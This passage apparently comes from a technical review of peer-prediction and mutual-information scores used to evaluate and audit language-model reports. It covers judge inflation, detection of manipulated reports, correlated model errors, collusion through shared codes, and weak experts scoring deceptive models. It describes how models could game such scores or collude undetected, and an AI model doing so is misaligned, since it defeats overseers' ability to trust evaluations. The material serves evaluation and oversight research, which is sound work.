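| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.400 | 0.315 | 5 | 20 |
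| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.450 | 0.301 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.539 | 0.631 | 0.477 | 0.256 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.492 | 0.528 | 0.452 | 0.208 | 10 | 26 |

#### Agreement with human ratings

The judges agree best with people on every dataset. Their lead is widest on news summaries, where even the weakest judge has almost twice the correlation of the best information score. Human raters care about clarity, relevance and correctness, and a judge can take all of these into account. An information score reflects them only where they affect the overlap with another text. Correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 with human ratings are too low to treat an information score as a measure of quality.

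The estimator also matters a great deal. With the same critic, estimating total variation directly from graded answers about each claim gave correlations of −0.292 and −0.396 on the two student collections, so better reviews tended to score lower. This is probably because the formula for matched pairs, ½|1 − 1/r|, gives a higher score to strong contradiction than to strong support. A claim graded as strongly supported by the report has a ratio r of 8 and scores 0.44, while a claim graded as strongly contradicted has an r of 1/8 and scores 3.5. If the ratios were correct, matched pairs with such low ratios would be rare and the average would still estimate TVD-MI, but the individual scores might still rank reports poorly.

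#### Which degradations TVD-MI misses

TVD-MI always fell when the researchers replaced a report with one about another source, which should be the easiest change for a same-source critic to detect. It missed half of the 30 other degradations, including extreme compression on five of seven datasets and rewriting from weak context on four of six. Deleting every other sentence did not significantly lower the score on two datasets, whether or not a model filled the gaps.

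The critic-based score missed reversed verdicts in two of the three review collections, with effects of −0.05 standard deviations on ICLR 2026 and −0.01 on the student reviews with peer references. A review changed to recommend rejection is still recognisably about the same paper, so the critic still labels it "same". The statement-level score detected the reversals in all three collections because it checks individual claims, and a reversed review no longer supports claims about the paper's merits.

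In three of the 15 misses, TVD-MI rose significantly. Compressing medical answers to about a tenth of their length raised it by 0.34 standard deviations, and compressing news summaries raised it by 0.19. Filling the gaps in medical answers also raised it by 0.19. By the data processing inequality, the true value cannot rise when the altered report uses only the original one. The score most likely rose because the critic detects the overlap more easily in a short text. TVD-MI has a perfect record on the inflation tests, but those tests did not include these simple changes, which do raise the score.

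Rewriting from weak context was hard to detect with any of the scores. It accounts for all three misses of the statement-level score, and some judges rated the rewritten reports higher than the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the rewritten medical answers 1.18 standard deviations higher. Xu and colleagues count this as a serious failure of the judge, but the test has a weakness on question-answering datasets, where the "degraded" report is a new answer that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the question alone. A capable model can answer many questions well without further context, so some of the new answers may be better than the ones they replaced.

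#### When a score resists because it does not react

A score that gave every report the same number would pass all 30 inflation tests and miss all 37 degradations, so resistance to inflation means little by itself. TVD-MI failed no inflation tests but missed 15 degradations, which suggests that some of its robustness is insensitivity. The statement-level score also failed no inflation tests, but it detected 34 of the 37 degradations, so insensitivity is a poor explanation for its robustness.

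Noise also helps a score pass, because a score fails only if its rise is statistically significant. When a model rephrased the ICLR reviews, GEM rose by 0.07 ± 0.05 standard deviations and failed. When it rephrased the medical answers, TVD-MI rose by 0.08 ± 0.15 and passed. With a margin of ±0.15, a true rise of 0.1 would be significant only about one time in four. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in the critic's answers, in how claims are split and in which unrelated references are chosen can obscure the results of such tests.

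A stricter test would set a limit on the acceptable rise in advance and pass a score only if the whole interval lies below that limit. With a limit of 0.10, the statement-level score would pass the rephrasing test on the first student collection, where it changed by 0.00 ± 0.07. TVD-MI changed by −0.01 ± 0.16 and would fail the same test, because its interval includes rises of up to 0.15.

GEM's seven failures are mostly small effects that are detectable because its scores are less noisy. Five come from ICLR 2026, where every change except adding meaningless filler raised the score. The 2025 paper that introduced GEM found no significant rise from rephrasing ICLR 2023 reviews. Xu and colleagues suspect that their newer rephrasing instruction has a stronger effect because it also lets the model reorganise a review, which can make the review easier to match with the reference.

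Some of the judges' failures involved much larger effects. Shifting reviews towards praise raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by 1.09 to 1.74 standard deviations on the three review collections. On the first student collection, the same shift left GPT-5-mini's average unchanged and lowered the averages from both Claude models, but these newer judges still failed 18 to 20 of the 30 tests. Some of these failures are open to interpretation, since rephrasing can make a text clearer, and a judge asked about quality may reasonably reward that. This explanation doesn't apply to meaningless filler, which raised GPT-4o-mini's scores on all three review collections.

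Claude Haiku 4.5 allows the fairest comparison between the two approaches. It failed 20 inflation tests as a judge but none as the critic inside the statement-level score, where it also missed fewer degradations. Xu and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the design of the score, not the model. The evidence supports this for the changes they tried, but these were all fixed in advance, as in the first study, and they list adaptive tests as future work.

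A judge with the source or a good reference is a better guide to quality than a statement-level score when nobody has a reason to game the judge. When a model might adjust its style to raise the judge's score, the statement-level score is a useful check because style affects it much less. A report that gets a high score from the judge but a low statement-level score is a good candidate for human review.

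### From a score to a flag

Deciding which reports to investigate requires a threshold, and the share of manipulated reports in the collection then matters as much as the AUC.

Suppose the scores of faithful and manipulated reports are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the AUC is 0.75. The two averages are then 0.95 standard deviations apart. If the evaluator accepts a false alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below the faithful average and 0.33 below the manipulated one. About 37% of manipulated reports fall below it.

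Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports are manipulated. The threshold flags about 19 of them, along with 95 of the 950 faithful reports. Only about one in six of the 114 flags is correct, and 31 manipulated reports are missed. The flags still help a reader with limited time, because 114 reports picked at random would include only about six manipulated ones. But a flag is not enough to justify accusing anyone, and the lack of one is only weak evidence that a report is faithful.

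The table repeats the calculation for other AUCs, again with a false alarm rate of 10% and 50 manipulated reports in 1,000.

| AUC | Manipulated reports caught | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.544 | 13% | 7 | 95 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 19 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.91 | 73% | 37 | 95 | 28% |
| 0.98 | 95% | 47 | 95 | 33% |

Even an excellent score produces mostly false flags at this setting, because faithful reports outnumber manipulated ones by 19 to 1. A stricter threshold raises the share of flags that are correct but misses more manipulated reports. With an AUC of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 1%, about 4 of 14 flags are correct, and the score misses 46 manipulated reports.

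The detection rate implied by an AUC also depends on the assumed shape of the score distributions. Suppose a critic gives only yes/no labels and answers "different" for 10% of faithful reports and 60% of manipulated ones. Its AUC is also 0.75, but its detection rate is 60% at the same false alarm rate. Another yes/no critic with the same AUC might answer "different" for 40% of faithful reports and 90% of manipulated ones. To lower its false alarm rate to 10%, the evaluator would have to ignore three-quarters of its flags at random, which would reduce its detection rate to about 23%. An evaluator should therefore measure the detection rate at the intended threshold, on reports similar to the ones to be checked, instead of deriving it from a published AUC.

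The AUCs from Robertson and Koyejo would also be too optimistic for an auditor, for two reasons. First, every pair in their calculation contains at least one faithful report, but an auditor doesn't know whether the peer report is faithful. Second, they compare pairs only within the same source, whereas a single threshold for all sources would flag faithful reports on papers that are hard to match and miss manipulated ones on papers that are easy to match. Comparing each report with others on the same source reduces this second problem.

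More peer reports can help considerably. If the noise in each comparison were independent, averaging over four peer reports would double the gap relative to the noise, raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.91 and the detection rate from 37% to 73%. The real gain will be smaller because some of the noise comes from the report itself and is the same in every comparison.

Averaging over a model's reports does not help detect manipulation when it is rare. In the example above, if the model manipulates 5% of its reports, its average falls by about 0.05 standard deviations, less than the standard error of 0.07 for an average over 200 reports. The near-perfect separation that Robertson found on PubMed comes from models that followed the same instruction on every article.

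## Agreement that comes from shortcuts, shared errors or collusion

Even an exact measurement of the information two reports share does not show where that information came from. Two models' reports may match because both models read the document, but also because both learned the same mistake, looked only at the title, or follow a code unrelated to the content. More samples and a better critic do not distinguish these cases, because the shared information is real in all of them.

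### Shared errors

Suppose three models answer balanced yes/no questions. One is right 90% of the time. The other two copy the same source, which is right 60% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the first model's.

The copies always agree, so their TVD-MI with each other is 0.50, the maximum for balanced yes/no answers. The good model matches a copy when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, so its TVD-MI with each copy is only 0.08. Each copy therefore averages (0.50 + 0.08)/2 = 0.29 over its two peers, while the good model averages 0.08 and ranks last.

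Adding good models fixes this slowly. Two good models that err independently agree on 82% of the questions and share 0.32 bits of mutual information, still less than the copies share. If the pool contains two copies, it takes three good models to outscore them, and the margin is small (0.20 to 0.185). In a large pool, about 64% of the models must be good for them to outscore the copies. Kong's proof that such scores rank participants correctly does not cover this case, because it requires answers that are independent given the truth.

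Two models' reports can be independent given the *source*, as the definitions of these measures assume, and still share errors. If both models misread a passage in the same way every time, their reports on it don't vary, so they are independent once the passage is fixed. Across many passages, the reports still share a lot of information, and some of it is wrong.

### How strongly models' errors correlate

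*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions have up to ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and architecture.

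Models with different brand names can be nearly the same. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An evaluator who used one as a peer for the other would be comparing a model with something close to itself.

Errors are still correlated in much newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better, on pairs with a trusted label. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the design-effect formula used earlier for pairs that share a source, the three judges are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent ones. The correlation estimate is based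 on only about 30 errors per judge, and its 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.68. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Changing the provider made little difference to how strongly judges' errors correlated. The correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Mixing levels of capability made more difference, with a correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one. But weak judges also make many more mistakes. A pool of eleven frontier and open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

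Numerical answers show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlate at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for human forecasters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 models. Their average errors on each question correlate at 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 when a few extreme questions are given less weight. Repeated answers from a single model, measured against that model's own average on the question, correlate at almost exactly zero. A model's answers to a question therefore vary independently around a shared bias, so asking it thirty times averages out the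 noise but does not reduce the bias.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole pool of models fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, with errors that are uncorrelated between every pair. All three could be wrong together on an eighth of the questions, on a quarter of them, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong, so no choice of peers from that pool could supply the right answer. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicts 2.1%, although the 95% interval for the observed rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

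Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) lists 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got "wrong". On one of them every model chose the same option, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test. Such flaws are unlikely to explain most of the correlation between models' errors. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' shared error by about 5%.

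All of these measurements come from short answers, ratings or forecasts. A model summarising a document can take the facts from the text, so gaps in its knowledge should matter less than they do on an exam. Shared habits in what models emphasise or leave out may matter more.

### Correct minority views

A model loses points for answering correctly where its peers share a mistake. Suppose four models give the same wrong answers to 10% of balanced yes/no questions and make no other errors, while a fifth is always right. The total variation mutual information is 0.50 between any two of the four and 0.40 between each of them and the fifth. Each of the four therefore averages 0.475, while the perfect model averages 0.40.

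The fifth model could raise its score to 0.50 by repeating the common mistake. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because a model trained on similar text may know both the correct answer and the popular wrong one, and the wrong one is not a processed version of the correct one. For the same reason, the inequality does not prevent a model from raising its score by padding its response with source-specific detail.

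*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, although some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but finding the best model requires known answers.

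Using a judge model instead of agreement does not solve the problem of shared errors. When Kim and colleagues used individual models' answers in place of the answer key, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers it marked as wrong.

In free text, a reviewer with a minority view gets a lower statement-level score for contradicting a claim that the peers share, but not for noticing a flaw that nobody else mentions. Such contradictions are worth checking against the source before treating the low score as a sign of manipulation. Robertson and Koyejo likewise recommend using TVD-MI alongside domain-specific judgement and not as a ranking on its own.

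### Shortcuts and collusion

A review written from the abstract alone still has the right topic, terminology and main claims, which are most of what two honest reviews share. In the paper that introduced GEM, Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews of 300 ICLR 2023 papers with reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts. GEM scores fell by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 when the researchers instead deleted every other sentence of the human reviews. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored the abstract-only reviews 0.72 standard deviations higher than the human reviews.

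Colluding models can agree without reading even the abstract. If two models answer "yes" to every odd-numbered question and "no" to every even-numbered one, their mutual information, measured by total variation, is 0.50, compared with 0.32 for two honest models that are each right 90% of the time. The colluders share no information with honest peers, so they stand out when they are a small group in a large honest pool, but not when they are a large one.

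In free text, the common signal could be a phrase or a code computed from the document. Robertson and Koyejo tested something close to this when they inserted markers, which were short codes derived from the context. The markers may have linked reports on the same post without adding anything about its content, which may be why they raised the score more than the other surface changes did.

Models can also share a convention without communicating, because they had the same training. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reference review came from GPT-4o, their method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score. They therefore require references that contain original information from people.

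### Conditioning on the cheap information

If the evaluator knows what the shortcut is, it can be removed from the score. *Conditional mutual information* measures how much two reports share beyond what a third variable Z already reveals:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(z) Σ P(x, y | z) · log( P(x, y | z) / [P(x | z)P(y | z)] )

For each value of Z, such as each topic, the formula compares real pairs with the baseline for that topic, then averages over topics. The *chain rule* for Shannon information connects it to the unconditioned measure:

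I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

If the peer report Y always reveals the topic Z, then I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y), so I(X; Y) is the information X gives about the topic, I(X; Z), plus the information X and Y share beyond it, I(X; Y | Z).

Suppose there are eight equally likely topics, so naming the topic gives 3 bits of information, and that reading the document gives another 0.5 bit.

| Report | Unconditioned | Conditioned on topic |
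|---|---|---|
| Written after reading | 3.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Written from the title | 3.0 bits | 0 bits |

Without conditioning, the report written from the title gets 86% of the score of the careful one. With conditioning, it gets nothing.

Total variation has no chain rule, and without conditioning on the topic it does even worse here. Suppose the extra half bit comes from a balanced yes/no verdict on which two careful reports agree 89% of the time. The unconditioned TVD-MI is then 0.875 for both the careful report and the one that gives only the topic, so reading the document adds nothing to the score. This happens because any same-topic pair is more likely to be real than shuffled, even when the verdicts conflict. Conditioned on the topic, the careful report scores 0.39 and the other scores 0. For a same-source critic, drawing the shuffled pairs from the same topic has the same effect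 as conditioning.

#### GEM with a synopsis

GEM-S, the variant of GEM that puts a synopsis z of the source in both prompts, applies this idea to text. Its score is

log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | z).

Using the abstract as the synopsis increased the drop for abstract-only reviews from 0.19 to 0.57 standard deviations and raised the rank correlation with an instructor's grades for student reviews from 0.43 to 0.48.

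The choice of synopsis can change which reviewers score highest. Xu and colleagues had a range of models review ICLR papers and compared them with human reviewers. Under GEM, and under GEM-S with the abstract as the synopsis, several large models scored above the human average. When the synopsis also included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors state, the human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models collect points the authors already made, while people leave them out to save effort.

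Conditioning also makes the score less sensitive to lost information. When GPT-4o filled the gaps left by deleted sentences, GEM fell by 0.31 standard deviations but GEM-S by only 0.21. Some of what those reviews lost was probably already in the abstract, and the smaller quantity left after conditioning is harder to distinguish from noise.

The synopsis must come from the source, not the reports, because conditioning on something computed from both reports can make independent reports dependent. For example, if X and Y are independent coin tosses and Z records whether they match, X and Y share no information, but given Z, each determines the other.

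### Detecting workers who copy a language model

People who label data online can save effort by copying a language model's answers, and those who use the same model will agree with each other. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) applies conditioning to this problem, using as Z the answers a language model gives when the organiser asks it the same questions.

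1. Sort the questions by the language model's answer, for example into those it labelled toxic and those it labelled harmless.
2. Within a group, compare a worker's answer with a peer's answer to the same question. The worker gains a point if the two answers agree, meaning that the combination is more common in this group than chance would predict.
3. Compare the worker's answer with the peer's answer to another question in the same group, and subtract a point if those agree.
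4. Average over many questions.

Copied answers vary little within a group, so they agree about as often on different questions as on the same one, and the points cancel. The expected score for honest workers is the conditional version of TVD-MI. Zhang and colleagues write the formula without the factor ½, but their scoring rule adds up only the positive differences, which gives the version with it.

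Suppose the copied-source example has two good models and two copies, and Z is the copied source. Without conditioning, the copies' mutual information with their three peers averages 0.22, and the good models' averages 0.16. Given Z, a copy has no variation left, so it shares 0 with every other model. The two good models still share 0.31 with each other, so each averages 0.10 over its three peers. With only one good model in the pool, every model would score 0, because the good model would have no honest peer to share information with.

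#### Assumptions and theorem

The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the organiser's sample. Once Z is known, a worker's copied answer must say almost nothing more about the truth, with an error of at most ε_i for worker i. Once Z and the truth are both known, two workers' copied answers must be almost independent, with an error of at most ε. For questions with C possible answers, let

ε̂ = (ε + ε_i + ε_j)·C² + (ε_i + ε_j)·C³.

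If the scorer knows which answer pairs count as agreement, and two careful workers' answers share more than ε̂ of information given Z, the theorem guarantees that no combination of strategies earns a worker more than ε̂ above what she earns when everyone is honest. Honest work also earns strictly more than any *naive* strategy, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and fills in the rest at random or from a language model.

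The bound is very loose. With yes/no answers and all three errors at just 0.01, ε̂ is 0.28. In the three yes/no datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, their measure was between 0.15 and 0.26 for two human workers, so the theorem would not apply. With five possible answers, ε̂ is 3.25, about twice the measure's largest possible value.

A weaker assumption is enough if only naive strategies need to be ruled out. It requires that, given Z, two careful workers share more information than two copiers do, and more than a copier and a careful worker do. It does not cover workers who combine their own judgement with the language model's answer, for example by answering "yes" whenever either one is "yes". Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two such workers outscore honest ones.

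#### Detection results

The first collection contains 3,459 social media comments, each labelled by five workers as hateful or not, offensive or not, and toxic or not. The second contains 10,461 pairs of model answers, and labellers rated on a five-point scale which answer was better. Zhang and colleagues replaced some workers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied a language model, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common label nearly every time. The table shows the AUC for separating cheats from the original workers. The "EM" columns give results for a classic method that estimates each worker's error rates by expectation-maximisation.

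| Labels | GPT-4: not conditioned | GPT-4: conditioned | GPT-4: EM | Phi-3.5: not conditioned | Phi-3.5: conditioned | Phi-3.5: EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Offensive | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Toxic | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Preferences | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

When the cheats copied GPT-4, conditioning hardly mattered for the three yes/no labels but helped a lot on preferences, mainly in the worst runs. The 10th-percentile AUC on preferences was 0.43 without conditioning and 0.77 with it. An AUC below 0.5 means the score ranked cheats above honest workers more often than not. The EM method did better when the cheats copied Phi-3.5 on preferences, and it generally works well when copiers are few or use different models, because they then look like outliers.

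These AUCs measure how well the method distinguishes cheating workers from honest ones, using all of each worker's answers. Workers answered 73 questions on average in the first collection and about 180 in the second, so the AUCs are little evidence of how well the method would detect a single copied answer. The test also counts the original workers as honest. Some of them may have cheated, which would make the method look worse than it is.

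A language model's answers to half of the questions were usually enough for the conditioned score to beat the unconditioned one. If the organiser does not know which model the workers copy, Zhang and colleagues suggest conditioning on each candidate model's answers in turn and keeping the lowest score.

### What conditioning leaves behind

A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the organiser's sample doesn't match the copied answers exactly. Suppose two workers and the organiser each ask the same model yes/no questions, and each gets the model's usual answer 90% of the time. The mutual information between the two workers' answers is 0.32, and conditioning on the organiser's sample only reduces it to 0.12.

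More shared information remained in the preference data. Given a third GPT-4 answer, two GPT-4 answers still shared 0.256 on Zhang and colleagues' scale, more than the 0.225 that two human labellers shared. The weaker assumption therefore failed in this case, although it held in the other 99 combinations of models and labels they tabulate for pairs of copiers. The method still detected copiers with an AUC of 0.85, probably because most of a copier's peers were human. If most workers had copied GPT-4, the copiers could have scored higher than the honest workers.

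Conditioning on one model also fails to remove agreement that the model does not reproduce. This includes agreement from a private code that the evaluator has not discovered, and from a mistake that all the peers make but the organiser's model does not. Conditioning on the entire source would remove every signal computed from it, including the content of honest reports. Any remaining dependence would indicate direct communication or shared randomness.

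Conditioning on Z can also remove agreement that comes from careful work. If the language model is more accurate than the people, Z already contains most of what careful workers agree on, and what remains may be their shared mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the method to tasks where human judgement is the standard. When every report comes from a language model, the honest answer and the low-effort one may even come from the same model. In that case, a more suitable Z is what the model writes when it sees only the title or abstract.

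Conditioning on text is harder than conditioning on labels. Zhang and colleagues turned reviews of 500 ICLR 2024 papers into lists of 19 scores, one for each aspect such as novelty or clarity, and removed from each list the component it shared with a model-written review. They detected simulated cheats better by comparing the remainders than by comparing the full lists, but the theorem does not cover this version.

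### Repeated answers from one model

High mutual information between reports from different models is a good sign unless it comes from one of the causes above, but between successive answers from one model to the same question, it can be a bad sign. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) introduced this idea to separate two reasons why a model's answers vary. The question may have several good answers, or the model may not know the answer.

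Their method, *iterated prompting*, works as follows.

1. Ask the model the question and collect several answers.
2. Add one of those answers to the prompt, ask again, and repeat this for each answer.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing.
4. Use the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely each group is, both with and without each earlier answer in the prompt. Together these give a joint distribution of successive answers.
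5. Calculate the mutual information between the first answer and the next.

Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often to each of two questions, and is then asked each question again with its first answer in the prompt. On the first question, it still gives A and B equally often whichever answer the prompt contains, so the mutual information between its first and second answers is 0. On the second, it repeats the answer in the prompt 90% of the time, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The model's first answers look equally uncertain in both cases, but they affect its later answers only on the second question.

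The reasoning behind the method is that someone who knows the answer, or knows all the good answers, should not change their mind after hearing one of their own earlier replies. Successive answers from such a person would be independent. Let Q be the model's joint distribution of two successive answers, with Q₁ and Q₂ for each answer separately, and let P₁ and P₂ be the correct distributions. Then

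D_KL(Q ‖ P₁P₂) = I_Q + D_KL(Q₁ ‖ P₁) + D_KL(Q₂ ‖ P₂).

None of the terms on the right can be negative, so the mutual information I_Q is a lower bound on how far the model's answers are from the correct distribution. A high value therefore indicates a problem if independence is the right standard for the question.

Low mutual information does not show that the answer is correct. A model that confidently gives the same wrong answer every time has a mutual information of 0, because the other two terms contain all of its error. The method therefore misses the consistent mistakes that comparison with peers also misses.

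Iterated prompting also uses a different baseline from peer comparisons. Peer comparisons look for dependence across many sources, while iterated prompting holds the question fixed. The study of numerical estimates found that separate answers from one model are almost independent given the question, so the dependence that iterated prompting detects has to come from placing an earlier answer in the prompt.

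*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the method to computer programs. It groups the generated programs by symbolic clustering, adjusts their probabilities for length, and treats high mutual information as a sign that the model is uncertain. Like GEM, it needs access to the model's probabilities.

The wording of the second prompt also affects the measured mutual information. A model trained to defer to users may repeat a suggested answer even when it would otherwise answer correctly. If the prompt asks for "another" answer, the model may avoid repeating itself, and this negative dependence raises mutual information just as repetition does. A threshold therefore has to come from testing the same model, with the same prompt wording, on questions with known answers.

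## Scoring and training stronger models with a weaker one

A language model has to compare each report with its peers, but the models that most need checking may be stronger than any model the evaluator trusts. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) argue that a weak model is enough for this comparison and may even work better than a strong one. They also use the weak model's scores to train a larger model.

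### How a small model scores a large one

First, several models, called *participants*, answer the same question. A separate model, the *expert*, then scores them. The expert is often the weakest model in the experiment.

1. The expert receives three earlier questions with the answers that participants A and B gave to them, then the new question and A's answer to it.
2. The expert processes B's actual answer token by token, which gives log p(B's answer given A's answer).
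3. The expert does the same without any of A's answers, which gives log p(B's answer).
4. A gets the first figure minus the second as its score.
5. The steps repeat for every pair of participants in both directions, and each participant's scores add up to its total.

This is the log ratio that GEM uses, without the rewriting step. The answers include the participants' written reasoning, which makes up most of the text and so influences the score most.

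Suppose the questions have four equally common options. A and B are honest and agree on 70% of the questions, with their disagreements spread evenly over the other three options. The expert can't answer the questions itself, but it has learned how often A and B agree. Without seeing A's answer, it gives B's answer a probability of 0.25. With A's answer, that probability rises to 0.70 if the two agree and falls to 0.10 if they don't. A scores ln(0.70/0.25) ≈ 1.03 for an agreement and ln(0.10/0.25) ≈ −0.92 for a disagreement. The average score is 0.45 nats, which is the mutual information between their answers, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

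A deceptive model C might pick a false option at random and match B on only 6% of the questions. If the expert still predicted 70% agreement, C's average score would be −0.80. Mutual information can't be negative, and C's answers share 0.13 nats with B's because they show which option B probably didn't choose. An expert that accurately predicted how C's answers relate to B's would give C +0.13. If C instead always named the option after the one it believed correct, an expert whose predictions accounted for this rule would give it the full 0.45. The heavy penalty for lying therefore comes from the expert predicting that participants will agree.

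### The truthfulness theorem

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, meaning no participant can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score, although one in which everyone relabels their answers consistently can give the same score.

The proof assumes that all participants and experts share the same *prior*, or beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. The experts must report the probabilities that follow from this prior, and the scheme scores their predictions to give them an incentive to do so. The proof also assumes that a lie can only be a function of the participant's own honest answer and that participants do not collude.

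Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and prove a second theorem that doesn't assume one. Under this theorem, a participant can expect to gain at most a small amount by lying if there are enough participants and experts, they all come from the same varied population, and their beliefs don't differ too much. Most of the paper's experiments used one expert and a few participants, so the theorem offers little support for those experiments.

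Even under the shared prior, a participant has no reason to report information that only it has, because that information does not help anyone predict its peers. In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest that a large and diverse group would help with this problem and with collusion, but they describe both remedies as closer to heuristics than robust solutions.

Theorems about strategic participants may also be a poor fit for language models. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu applied several variants of Prelec's method to four models' judgments of 871 code review items. Every variant was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. Liu attributes this to the models' shared pretraining, which makes their errors dependent, and to their not being strategic agents.

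### Tests against deceptive models

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 27B as participants, and six experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Within each experiment, all participants were copies of one model with different prompts. The deceptive copies had instructions to give false but extremely convincing answers, and a language model then removed any hints that the answers were false. The questions came from a collection of 37,079 that covered 85 domains, from mathematics to law.

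Qiu and colleagues measured how well a participant's score predicted whether the participant was honest. Peer prediction improved as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. An LLM judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. The same trend appeared with MisleadLM, which became misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

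Their explanation is that a weak expert depends more on what it reads. An expert that starts by giving B's answer a probability of 0.65 can gain at most ln(1/0.65) ≈ 0.43 nats from a helpful report, while one that starts at 0.25 can gain up to 1.39 nats. A weak expert may also be easier to mislead, which lowers a deceptive participant's score further.

Detecting lies is different from detecting errors. The table shows how each score correlates with whether an answer was correct, for participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

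| Size of the expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| LLM judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. The best peer prediction correlation, 0.19, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61 if correct and incorrect answers are equally common and the scores are bell-shaped. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no label, but a bell-shaped score that separated the two groups perfectly would still give a correlation of about 0.8. Averaging by subject gives a stronger correlation with accuracy, 0.50 overall, though it varies from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

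The expert's size also doesn't reliably predict how well it detects deception. In another test, one honest and one deceptive copy of a model answered each question. Across six participant models, the honest copy scored higher on an average of 73% of questions with Qwen2.5 0.5B as the expert, 58% with the 3B version and 74% with the 7B version. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers.

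The theorem cannot explain these two-participant results. Mutual information is symmetric, so if the expert's probabilities are consistent, A's answer should help predict B's about as much as B's helps predict A's, and an honest and a deceptive participant should get about the same score. In the paper's illustrative example, one participant's answer improves the prediction of another's by 14.8, while the reverse improvement is only 1.3. The method distinguishes honest from deceptive participants because the expert's probabilities are inconsistent in a way that often happens to favour honest text. This may not hold for other models or other kinds of lies.

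Anyone who implements the method should also check whether the code pairs each participant with itself. The algorithm as printed includes each participant's score for predicting its own answer, but the proof leaves this term out. The term is larger for long or unusual answers, whether or not they are true. In the same illustration, it accounts for 24.3 of one participant's total score of 33.8.

### Whether most participants must be honest

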